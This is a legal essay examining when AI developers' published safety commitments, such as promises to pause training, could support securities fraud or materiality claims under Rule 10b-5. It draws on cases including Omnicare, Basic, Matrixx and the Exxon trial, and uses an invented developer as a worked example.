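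In the Cruise case, the court dismissed claims over the phrase "fully driverless" but not over "Level 4 autonomy", a category with technical criteria from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, conclude that technical terms are riskier than plain English because judges cannot easily assess them at the start of a case. Law360 gives a more ordinary reason for the dismissal: Cruise had consistently explained that "fully driverless" meant only that no safety driver sat in the car, and it had disclosed that it used remote operators.

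Under either account, a developer would risk liability if it wrote "this model has ASL-3 safeguards" and some of the safeguards were missing. ASL-3 is a technical term, and a court could check the claim against Anthropic's published definition.

### Promises and scienter

A broken promise to pause is fraud only if the company's leaders did not intend to keep it, or knew they could not, when they made it.

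The Supreme Court applied this idea to Rule 10b-5 in *Wharf (Holdings) Ltd. v. United International Holdings, Inc.* (2001). Wharf, a Hong Kong company, had sold an American firm an option to buy 10% of its new cable television business. Internal documents suggested Wharf had never intended to let the firm use the option. Wharf argued that this was an ordinary broken contract, but the Court held that selling an option while secretly intending not to honour it was deceptive. An investor in an AI company would have a less direct case. The buyer in *Wharf* paid for the empty promise itself, whereas someone who buys shares in a developer gets the shares, and the promise to pause is one of many things that might have influenced the purchase.

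A promise can also be false because the company knows it cannot keep it. Suppose a developer signs loan agreements under which a three-month delay would put it in default, and just afterward promises to pause for as long as necessary. Its chief executive may sincerely hope to keep the promise, but the company already knows it cannot afford a pause that long.

A promise with a private condition is a harder case. A company's leaders might publish an unqualified promise to pause but agree among themselves to pause only if their rivals do too. They do intend to pause in some circumstances, but investors believe the promise is stronger than it is. That looks like a half-truth, although it would be difficult to prove unless someone had written the condition down.

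A false statement is not fraud without scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. Proving that a promise to pause was false usually proves scienter too, because it involves showing that the company never meant to pause. A statement about a present fact can more easily be false without scienter. If a developer writes that it tests every model, but an engineer has skipped one without telling anybody, the statement is false even though the executives who approved it were honest. Carelessness in checking would not be enough for fraud, although ignoring repeated warnings from staff might be. In *SolarWinds*, the judge thought the SEC had "easily" made its case on Brown's scienter at that stage, because of what Brown allegedly knew from internal assessments.

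Most of the evidence would be inside the developer, and might include drafts of the framework with executives' comments, board minutes, test logs, or messages in which safety staff warned that a published claim was wrong. Budgets and training schedules that left no room for a pause would be relevant too, though a company can plan for the outcome it hopes for and still mean to stop if it must. Dates matter a great deal. An email from 2026 calling a promise unrealistic is weak evidence of what the sender intended in 2023, and a reversal two weeks after publication is more suspicious than one after two years. Williams and Freund's doubts about whether Anthropic would pause are evidence of what outsiders expected, not of what its leaders intended.

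Private investors must find much of this evidence before they have a right to demand it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to state facts that support a strong inference of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The Act also generally halts discovery, when each side must hand over documents, until the court rules on a motion to dismiss.

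Investors therefore depend on leaks, regulators' findings and former employees, whose accounts have to be specific. In one case against Tesla, a witness claimed that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew that the company was exaggerating, but the court found this too vague to show that Tesla's statements were false. The SEC has an advantage over investors because it can subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue.

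Companies can also make scienter harder to prove by warning investors about uncertainty. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that Tesla and Elon Musk had misled investors about self-driving technology, including when it would be ready. According to Pao and colleagues, Tesla had warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, and the court held that this undermined any inference of fraud from the missed deadlines. A developer that says in its framework that methods for measuring AI risk are immature would have a similar defense if its thresholds later proved unworkable.

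### Reasons as statements of fact

In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court was not convinced that a company's reasons for changing its mind are impossible to prove. A holding company wanted to buy out the minority shareholders of a Virginia bank, and the bank's directors asked them to support the deal at $42 a share. The directors wrote that they had approved it because it gave shareholders an opportunity to achieve a "high" value. Sandberg, a shareholder, sued, alleging that they had really approved it to keep their seats on the board. A jury agreed that the statement was misleading and found that the shares were worth $60.

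The Court held that when directors state a reason, they make a factual claim that they acted for that reason and another about its subject, in this case that $42 was a high price. Minutes, the directors' other statements and circumstantial evidence can support or undermine both claims. Even a vague word like "high" implies some factual basis when directors use it to describe a price. Sandberg still lost, because the majority owner had not needed the minority's votes and she could not show that the misleading statement had caused her loss.

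The Court also set a limit that matters a lot for safety policies. An investor cannot win by proving only that directors disbelieved what they said or had an undisclosed motive. The statement must also be false or misleading about its subject. The Court feared that investors could otherwise bring speculative suits based only on the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart", a phrase it borrowed from a case under section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5. Justice Scalia observed that this limit departed from modern tort law, under which a lie about one's own opinion can be fraudulent. He accepted it anyway because he thought Congress had never created this right to sue, and he preferred to keep the right narrow.

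The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can mislead in three ways:

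- *The speaker does not hold it.* A chief executive says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available", knowing that they rank second.
- *It contains a false fact.* The executive adds "because we use a patented technology", and the company does not use one.
- *It lacks the basis that a reasonable investor would assume.* A company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite.

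The Court repeated the limit from *Virginia Bankshares* for the first of these, so an executive who thought the TVs were second best would not be liable if they were in fact the best. It also limited the third, saying that a company need not disclose one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "we believe this model is safe to release" would probably not mislead investors by leaving out one researcher's dissent, but it might mislead them if nobody had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

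*Virginia Bankshares* concerned section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers requests for shareholders' votes. *Omnicare* concerned section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements and does not require proof of intent. Appeals courts have extended the reasoning in these cases to Rule 10b-5, which has similar wording. The Second Circuit did so with *Omnicare* in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). The Ninth Circuit adopted all three routes in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), and required an investor using the first to show that the opinion was both insincere and untrue.

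Under Rule 10b-5, the investor must also prove scienter. An executive who honestly forgot the lawyers' advice could be liable under section 11 but probably not for fraud. Context may also weaken a claim. The Court in *Omnicare* stressed that investors expect opinions in a registration statement to have a careful basis, but they may expect less of a blog post about safety.

Phrases such as "we believe" help a company but do not make it immune. GitLab's frequent use of "we believe" and "we think" counted in its favour when a California court dismissed claims that the software company had overstated its AI features. Pao and colleagues call such phrases an effective defensive tool, but the investors had also failed to identify any feature that fell short. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court refused to let those "magic words" protect every sentence that begins with them.

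### A developer that blames its rivals

Suppose a developer deletes its promise to pause and announces, "We made this change because our competitors are close behind us and have made no such promise." The papers for the meeting where the board approved the change mention competitors once. The rest is about a September launch, which a pause would delay by five months. The developer then sells shares to an investor, who later sees the papers and sues.

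If a company says it dropped a safety promise because its competitors are close behind and have made no such promise, and both facts are true, an investor who sues will probably lose. Only the company's hidden motive is left to challenge. Justice Scalia described almost this situation in *Virginia Bankshares*. As he read the ruling, directors who say they approved a deal for its high value are not liable for having a different motive, unless the value was not high and they knew it.

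The Court expected that people would rarely lie about their reasons without also saying something false about the world. That expectation looks doubtful for AI policies, because competition and scientific uncertainty are nearly always real. A developer that wants to protect a launch date can present whichever true consideration sounds best as its reason. The rule can then require the published reason to be accurate without requiring it to be the one that led the board to act.

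The result changes if the board papers report that the nearest competitor is a year behind, or that two competitors have made similar promises. The announcement is then false about its subject as well as about the board's motives. The papers prove this and also help to show that the directors knew it was false. An investor with those papers would have a strong case on falsity and scienter.

Real board papers would probably be more ambiguous. Launch dates matter to a company largely because of its rivals, so a slide that reads "a pause costs us September" may be consistent with the public explanation. The investor could argue that the explanation was "misleadingly incomplete", which is also a ground for liability under *Virginia Bankshares*. The directors in that case had disclosed that they would keep their seats after the merger, but not that they could not have expected to keep them if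 they had opposed it. The developer may have done something similar if it presented competition only as a reason why pausing alone would achieve nothing for safety, and left out the customers it stood to lose. A court might equally decide that reasonable investors already expect a company to care about its launch dates.

A more detailed explanation could give the investor a better claim. If the developer adds that "commercial considerations played no part", the board papers contradict a statement of fact. If it writes that it concluded "after a careful review" that pausing alone would not reduce the risk, it implies that someone reviewed the question. That would be misleading if nobody had, or if the safety team had and reached the opposite conclusion.

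The developer could have avoided this by giving no reason. In a footnote to *Virginia Bankshares*, the Court left open whether the directors had to explain their support for the merger, but wrote that the statement they did make "carried with it no option to deceive".

### "We may revise this policy"

Karnofsky answered critics of the Responsible Scaling Policy's 2026 revision partly by saying that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. A clause reserving that freedom is a good defense to the claim that a company promised never to change its policy. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Omnicare* that reasonable investors read a statement together with its hedges and disclaimers. Someone who has read both "we will pause" and "we may revise this policy" cannot reasonably expect the promise to pause to last forever. The clause also makes it harder to prove that the promise was insincere,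 because the company can reply that it meant to pause for as long as the policy was in force. A statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements may also protect listed companies.

A clause saying that a policy may change does not protect a false statement about present facts. A company that tests half its models cannot cure the sentence "we test every model" by adding such a clause. The clause also offers little protection once the company has decided to change the policy, because "may" implies that the question is still open. Courts have found risk warnings misleading when the supposedly hypothetical risk had already materialised. If a developer's board votes to delete its promise to pause, and a week later the developer tells investors that it "may" revise the promise, that statement is open to the same objection.

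Where the clause appears also matters. In *Virginia Bankshares* the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that true statements can neutralise a misleading one, but only when the inconsistency is obvious. Liability remains if it would "take a financial analyst to spot the tension". Under that test, the qualification in footnote 17 on page 13 of Anthropic's 2025 policy might not have neutralised the unqualified commitment at the front. A venture fund whose lawyers had read the whole document would have trouble claiming it was misled, but an employee deciding whether to keep shares might not have that trouble.

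In some clauses, the company also promises notice of changes, for example "we may revise this policy and will publish any changes". This makes the power to revise look more responsible and gives the company a procedure to follow. But investors then have a reason to take silence as confirmation that the old promise still stands, which would help them in a court that recognises a duty to update.

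## Whether a safety policy matters to a reasonable investor

A false statement about a safety policy violates Rule 10b-5 only if it is material, and investors may care far more about next quarter's sales than about a promise to pause AI development.

### The total mix

The test for materiality comes from a case about a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC and placed five nominees on its board. The board then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending it. The statement left out, among other things, that National's president now chaired TSC's board. An appeals court thought the omission was material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

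In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is not material merely because a reasonable shareholder might consider it important. It must be substantially likely that the shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed anyone's vote, but it must have had "actual significance" in the shareholder's deliberations. The Court also held that a judge should decide materiality without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ. That helps investors with a specific complaint, since a company that can't end a case early may prefer to settle. It doesn't help investors who sue over puffery, because judges routinely dismiss those claims at the start, as they did with claims about Cigna's code of ethics.

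In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5 in a dispute over an event that might never have happened. In 1976, Basic's officers began merger talks with another company, Combustion Engineering. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

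The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its likely magnitude for the company. Summaries such as NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describe this as multiplying the two, which is a useful way to think about it, although the Court wrote only of balancing. The Court approved an earlier remark by Judge Friendly that a merger in which a small company is bought out is the most important event in its life, "to wit, its death". Talks about such a merger can therefore be material early on, even if most such talks fail. A pause lasting years would not necessarily put an AI developer out of business, but it would come closer to doing so than most board decisions if the company depends on releasing new models.

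The Court refused to hold that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. To judge how probable a merger was, it suggested looking at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Similar evidence exists for a change of safety policy, such as a draft before the board or a training schedule that assumes the old rule no longer applies, so a planned change could be material before the company adopts it. But the Court also rejected the lower court's view that denying something makes it material, so a developer's false denial that it reworded a trivial clause would not be material.

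*Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned suggestive but inconclusive evidence of harm. Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy, and had received reports that users were losing their sense of smell. Zicam products made up 70% of its product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned, as Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* recounts, that medical experts and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. The Court rejected a statistical threshold but did not rule on what share of a company's revenue has to be at stake.

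The ruling did not make every bad report material. Justice Sotomayor wrote that "something more" is needed, which can come from the source, content and context of the reports. Matrixx had supplied a good deal of that context itself. HBW Insight (2011) notes that the company forecast growth of 50% and then 80% after learning of a researcher's presentation linking Zicam to the problem. The law firm Morgan Lewis points to a press release in which Matrixx suggested that studies had cleared Zicam, though it had run no studies on the question. An AI developer could get into similar trouble if it told investors that testing had shown its model to be safe when a few tests had suggested that the model could help someone make a pathogen. It could not defend itself just by saying that those results were inconclusive.

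### A developer worth $200 billion

Northmere is an invented AI developer with a market value of $200 billion. Its safety framework promises to pause training if safeguards fall behind, but the company drops the promise without telling anyone. Suppose a serious incident, such as a model helping attackers shut down a power grid, would cost shareholders $120 billion through lost customers, damages and the forced withdrawal of its products. Suppose also that the chance of such an incident in the next five years was 2% under the old policy and is 5% under the new one.

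The expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost, rises from $2.4 billion to $6 billion. The $3.6 billion increase is 1.8% of what Northmere is worth. An incident remains very unlikely, but many investors would want to know about a change of that size. However, this conclusion depends almost entirely on the probability of an incident, which nobody can measure.

| Rise in the chance of an incident | Rise in expected loss | Share of Northmere's value |
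|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.12 billion | 0.06% |
| 1 percentage point | $1.2 billion | 0.6% |
| 3 percentage points | $3.6 billion | 1.8% |
| 10 percentage points | $12 billion | 6% |

Sensible people could defend any row of this table. No developer has had an incident on this scale, so nobody can calculate from past cases how often they happen, let alone how much a particular paragraph of policy reduces the risk. A court would probably call an outside expert's figure speculation, but it might take an internal one more seriously. If Northmere's safety team had told the board that dropping the promise would more than double the risk, the investor could argue about what the company knew without having to prove that the team was right.

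The promise also had a cost for shareholders. Say there was a 15% chance that it would have forced Northmere to pause and lose $30 billion of value to rivals. Dropping the promise then saves an expected $4.5 billion, and shareholders come out $0.9 billion ahead overall. The share price might barely move when the news gets out, even though two large risks have changed.

A court could still find the change material, because good news can be as material as bad news. The plaintiffs in *Basic* had sold their shares too cheaply, before the company admitted that a buyer was interested. Northmere might similarly harm an employee who sells shares at a low price because she thinks the company is bound to pause.

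Estimating the chance of a pause is also less speculative than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A pause depends on the company's own rules, test results and schedule, which are close to the kind of evidence the Court listed in *Basic*. Karnofsky gave such an estimate when he described how soon Anthropic's old policy could have forced a pause. An investor trying to prove that a safety promise was material would have a stronger argument based on product delays than on the risk of catastrophe.

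Extreme outcomes have a limited effect on the calculation because Northmere's shareholders cannot lose more than the $200 billion their shares are worth, however many people an incident harms. Human extinction would also wipe out every other investment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who believed that estimate and cared only about returns would have little reason to sell one developer's shares and buy another's.

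### From the policy to the accounts

The example assumed that safety problems cost money. They could do so in several ways, most directly by driving away customers. Businesses that let an AI model write their software or handle their records have reason to prefer a supplier they think is careful. Anthropic wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, and that it could lose customers if it came to be seen as less focused on safety.

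Caution can also lose a developer customers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The dispute concerned limits on how customers may use the models rather than a framework for testing them, but it shows that a developer's published limits can affect its sales.

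A safety policy can also raise or lower a developer's regulatory risk. A developer with weak safeguards invites investigation after an accident. But Anthropic told investors that its strong public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company expects that it might face enforcement that similar rivals escape and be treated less favourably in government contracts. It still plans to keep speaking out.

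Investors may also care about a safety policy because of who would pay for an incident. Insurance normally turns a small chance of ruin into a predictable annual cost, so shareholders can stop thinking about it. Anthropic warned that this may not work for a catastrophic AI incident, because no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the damage. If that is right, more of the loss would fall on the company and its shareholders, which gives them more reason to care about the policy meant to prevent it.

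The evidence on staff is thinner. Experienced AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere, and some chose their employer because of its safety promises. A developer that softens those promises may have to pay these researchers more to stay or lose them to a competitor. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that some of the concern about catastrophic risk comes from "within our organization". That doesn't show that anyone would resign over a revised framework. An investor would need evidence of departures, or at least evidence that managers were worried about them.

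A safety policy probably matters most to investors because it can delay products. Anthropic also warned in the registration statement that its precautions could slow it down relative to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. For a company in that position, months without a new product would be expensive. Such a delay was not a remote possibility. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models about a month after Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that it would not slow down on its own.

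### Is a risk warning an admission?

An investor suing Anthropic over a softened promise would quote the passage about customers. SEC rules require companies to describe the material factors that make an investment risky, so a company that lists a risk at least suggests that it could be material. The passage is also much more specific than the usual warning about losing customers, because few technology companies could plausibly write that they might lose them by seeming less safe.

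Still, a company's lawyers have good reason to disclose too much, because omitting a risk that later materialises can bring a lawsuit, while adding one takes only a paragraph. In *Basic*, the Court repeated its fear from *TSC* that too low a standard would lead managers to bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) shows how long these disclosures can get. When a filing contains about 90 pages of warnings, including one more does not prove that anybody thought it important.

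Most risk factors describe what "could" happen. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic went further and conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been" circumvented. This admission does not establish that investors care about the safeguards, and a defendant could argue that investors who read it should not be surprised by another failure.

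The sentence about customers also concerns what they *perceive*. A quiet change to a safety policy would not drive them away until they heard about it. Until then, the company's revenue would look healthy, and anyone who bought its shares would be paying for sales that depended partly on customers not finding out. The passage is therefore more useful to an investor in a case about a concealed change than in a case about an announced one.

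Anthropic could respond by citing its warning about delay. If precautions both lose and attract sales, investors might reasonably think the two effects cancel out. But the total mix of information can change a great deal even when the net effect on value is small, as with Northmere. The two warnings together are decent evidence that safety policy affects revenue. They contain no figures, however, and a court cannot tell a significant effect from a trivial one without some idea of its size.

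Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as it can to investors. If so, a promise that seems central to safety researchers who read the policy may seem marginal to investors who read only the prospectus. The company could then argue that no reasonable investor gave the promise much weight.

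### Growth investors and the Exxon trial

The sceptical view is that people buy shares in AI companies for growth and ignore safety policies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and that prediction markets lowered their valuation of the company by about 4% because growth was slower than before. Investors this focused on growth probably don't read the details of safety disclosures, but they ought to be very interested in anything that could stop the next model from going on sale. The sceptical view is therefore a strong objection to the argument that safety policies matter to investors because of distant catastrophe, but a much weaker objection to the argument that they matter because they could delay a release.

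New York's case against Exxon Mobil shows how badly a materiality argument can fail at trial. In two reports published in March 2014, Exxon described how it planned for future climate regulation. It used a "proxy cost" of carbon, reaching about $80 a ton in rich countries by 2040, to forecast energy demand. It also required its businesses to include greenhouse gas costs, "where appropriate", when they requested funding for new projects. The attorney general alleged that Exxon had led investors to believe the two sets of figures were the same, when its planners were using different ones.

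New York sued under the Martin Act, its securities fraud statute, which does not require proof of intent or reliance. The state still had to prove materiality under the federal standard from *TSC*. On the last day of the trial, the attorney general dropped two further fraud claims that would have required proof that investors had relied on the misstatements (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Justice Barry Ostrager then rejected the rest of the case. His decision is attached to a letter from Exxon's lawyer in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (Anderson, 2020).

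Ostrager discussed materiality at length, but it was not the only reason the state lost, because he also found that Exxon's reports were not misleading. The state had said it would call investors whom Exxon had misled, but it called none. Its one stock analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, had read the reports about a year late and learned nothing new from them. He followed climate regulation because clients asked about it, but he never mentioned the reports in his research. Ostrager also wrote that no reasonable investor would base a decision on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away for projects that Exxon had not identified. The state separately accused Exxon of failing to write down a gas facility at Mobile Bay in 2015. Ostrager held that the omission would have been immaterial even on the state's figures, because the sum was less than 1% of Exxon's market value.

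An AI developer could use many arguments from the Exxon case. Safety frameworks, like Exxon's reports, describe a company's internal methods in general terms and rarely attach dollar amounts to them. An investor who cannot see how a capability threshold affects the budget is in much the same position as one who could not see Exxon's project models. Safety frameworks also contain many qualifiers like Exxon's "where appropriate."

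But the comparison fails on timing, because Exxon's costs lay decades ahead, while Anthropic's leaders thought the higher thresholds might be two years away. Exxon also had so many projects that a wrong assumption about some of them might matter little to the whole, whereas a pause could delay a developer's most important product. And Ostrager required a statement to be specific enough to guarantee "some concrete fact or outcome". A promise to stop training at a defined threshold comes much closer to meeting that standard than a general description of how a company thinks about carbon. His decision does not bind federal courts, but a judge who found a claim about AI safety too remote would have an obvious precedent to cite.

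### Looking for an answer in share prices

Both sides at the Exxon trial also tried to settle the question with event studies. In these studies, an economist estimates how much a share price would have moved on a given day without the news about the company, usually from the movement of the whole market. The difference between that estimate and the actual movement is the effect of the news. By convention, the effect is statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

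Eli Bartov, an expert for the state, studied three dates on which he thought the truth about Exxon had emerged. In January 2016, a newspaper reported that California was investigating the company. News of an SEC investigation followed that September, and New York filed its own complaint in June 2017. Another of the state's experts used Bartov's results to estimate shareholders' losses at $1.6 billion for all three dates, or about $460 million for the first alone.

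Only the first fall was significant at the 5% level. Allen Ferrell, Exxon's expert, pointed out that the January article was about climate science and did not mention the accounting figures at issue. He also found no rise in the share price the day after Exxon published its reports, when the supposed lie should have pushed it up. An earlier front-page story about New York's investigation had not moved the price significantly. Ostrager rejected the study entirely. He thought it circular to treat a fall caused by news of an investigation as evidence that the company had done something wrong.

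A study of AI safety news would face the same difficulty and some worse ones. Anthropic had no listed shares when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, so there was no daily price to examine. At a diversified company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, news about one laboratory's framework is a small part of what moves the share price. Companies also tend to announce policy changes alongside other news, and the price change reflects all of it. Researchers have a larger sample for dropped climate targets, because many of the companies involved are listed.

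Even a well-designed study can miss effects that matter. Suppose Northmere's shares typically move by 2% a day for reasons specific to the company (the standard deviation of its daily return, after removing the market's influence, is 2%). A single day's reaction would then have to exceed roughly 1.96 × 2%, or 3.9%, to be statistically significant, which is $7.8 billion. The $3.6 billion rise in expected losses from an incident and the net gain of $0.9 billion are both well below that, so the study would probably miss them. Failing to find a reaction would therefore be weak evidence that investors did not care. A judge might still hold it against the plaintiff, who has to prove that they did.

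### Investors who want more than money

The analysis so far assumes that a reasonable investor wants only to make money. Neither *TSC* nor *Basic* states this explicitly. The formula in *TSC* concerned what shareholders would consider important in deciding how to vote, and people can vote their shares for reasons other than profit.

There are still good arguments for considering only financial interests. The standard is objective, so a court ignores the peculiar concerns of a particular plaintiff, and financial return is the one aim that nearly all investors share. If any sincerely held value counted, a company would have to guess which of its practices might offend somebody, and investors would again receive too much trivial information. Private plaintiffs must prove an economic loss in any case. Ostrager took this approach in practice at the Exxon trial, where he looked at cash flow, analysts'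 ratings and the share price. He gave little weight to Natasha Lamb, an activist investor who had negotiated with Exxon over the 2014 reports, and noted that she neither owned nor recommended its shares.

Anthropic is a harder case because it is selling shares in a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic tells buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it has to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Someone who buys the shares partly because of that purpose is relying on what the company told them, so it would be odd for Anthropic to reply that such a person is unreasonable.

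The two views often lead to the same answer. A buyer who cares only about returns still needs to know how much profit the directors might give up for safety, and a promise to pause is some of the best information available on that. As part of a valuation before the filing, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but thought the score could end up anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. The open questions included whether founders would control the company and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, would keep its role.

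The financial and broader views differ on who is wronged when a change makes the company both less safe and more valuable. On the financial view, a hidden decision to drop a promise to pause is material because it should raise profits, and it harms investors who sold too early. On the broader view, it also deceives buyers who thought they were funding a company that would pause. Those buyers would have no financial loss, so they could not win a private suit under Rule 10b-5. The SEC does not have to prove loss, so the broader view would matter most in cases the agency brings.

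The argument from voting is weaker for Anthropic than its public benefit status might suggest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the directors, and a special share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders could not outvote them to restore a deleted promise. Investors could still sell their shares or decline to buy any, and Rule 10b-5 protects those decisions.

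## Privately held developers raising capital

OpenAI and Anthropic grew very large without listing shares on an exchange. They raised money through private placements, which are sales of securities to selected investors without public registration. OpenAI appears to still be private as of early December 2026, while Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for many years.

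*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces the rise of large private companies partly to the 2012 JOBS Act. The Act raised the number of shareholders of record at which a company must start reporting publicly from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count towards the limit, and a special purpose vehicle, which pools many people's money into one stake, counts as a single shareholder. A private developer therefore files no annual or quarterly reports in which it might have to discuss its safety policy, though it still has to obey the antifraud rules.

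### Which transactions count

Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, covers securities registered on an exchange and "any security not so registered", so a fund that buys new shares directly from a developer is plainly protected. A fund that lends the developer money through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, is almost certainly protected too. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the Supreme Court presumed that a note is a security unless it closely resembles an instrument such as a mortgage or an ordinary business loan.

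The rule also protects sellers, which matters to employees. In an employee tender offer, the company or an outside fund offers to buy employees' shares, usually at a fixed price. An employee who sells because of a misleading statement by the company is in a similar position to Timothy Finnerty, who sold his shares back to Stiefel and later won his case against the company.

In a resale, one shareholder sells to another and the developer may receive nothing. It can still be liable for a false public statement that influenced the deal, because the rule requires only a "connection" with a purchase or sale.

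Someone who buys into a special purpose vehicle may have no claim against the developer. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that people who had bought shares in a listed shell company could not sue over statements by Lucid, an electric carmaker that later merged with it, because they had not bought Lucid's shares. Lucid was private when its chief executive allegedly exaggerated its production plans. A developer could make the same objection to a buyer who owns part of a special purpose vehicle rather than part of the developer, and to Amazon shareholders suing over a statement by Anthropic.

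### Bargaining power and its legal price

Investors in listed companies can often use the fraud-on-the-market presumption, under which a court assumes that they relied on public misstatements through the share price. The presumption requires an efficient market, and private shares don't trade in one. A fund investing in a private developer must therefore show that it knew of the statement and that the statement affected its decision.

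The reliance requirement has a partial exception for silence. *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972) involved bank employees who bought shares from members of a Native American tribe without telling them that the shares sold for more elsewhere. The Supreme Court did not require the sellers to prove reliance, since it is hard to prove that you relied on something nobody told you. But the exception applies only when the case is mainly about an omission and the defendant had a duty to speak. It would not apply to an investor who says that a developer's published promise misled them, because that complaint is mainly about a statement.

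A large private investor can ask for the minutes of the safety committee, interview the head of security and refuse to invest until it gets an answer. It can also have the company guarantee particular facts in the purchase agreement. If a guarantee is false, the investor can usually sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

This access can weaken a fraud claim, because the investor's reliance has to be reasonable. A court will ask why a fund that spent two months examining the company never asked about a policy it now calls decisive.

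Purchase agreements often include a non-reliance clause, in which the investor confirms that it relied only on the statements in the contract. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that binds someone to waive compliance with the Act. Courts disagree about whether a non-reliance clause is such a waiver.

In *Rissman v. Rissman* (2000), Arnold Rissman had sold his third of Tiger Electronics, a family toy company, to his brother Randall for $17 million. He said Randall had assured him that the company would never be sold. Thirteen months later, Tiger sold its assets to Hasbro for $335 million. The Seventh Circuit rejected Arnold's fraud claim because he had signed a statement that he was not relying on any such assurance, and he could not prove fraud without reliance. Section 29(a) did not help him, because the statement did not waive his right to sue for fraud.

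The Third Circuit was less strict in *AES Corp. v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2003). It held that a non-reliance clause cannot automatically defeat a claim, because that would amount to a waiver, but that signing one is evidence that the buyer's reliance was unreasonable. A developer with such a clause would probably be safe under either approach if the investor can point only to a public web page. The developer would be unwise to count on the clause if its chief executive had lied in answer to a direct question.

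Private investors also cannot use Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers get their money back over a false statement in a prospectus without proving intent or reliance. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd Co.* (1995), which concerned the private sale of a packaging company, the Supreme Court held that "prospectus" means a document used in a public offering, so a pitch deck for a private round does not qualify.

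Private developers are more exposed than listed ones in one respect. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, that come with meaningful warnings, but it covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC. A private developer that promises to pause must rely instead on the older, judge-made principle that clear warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

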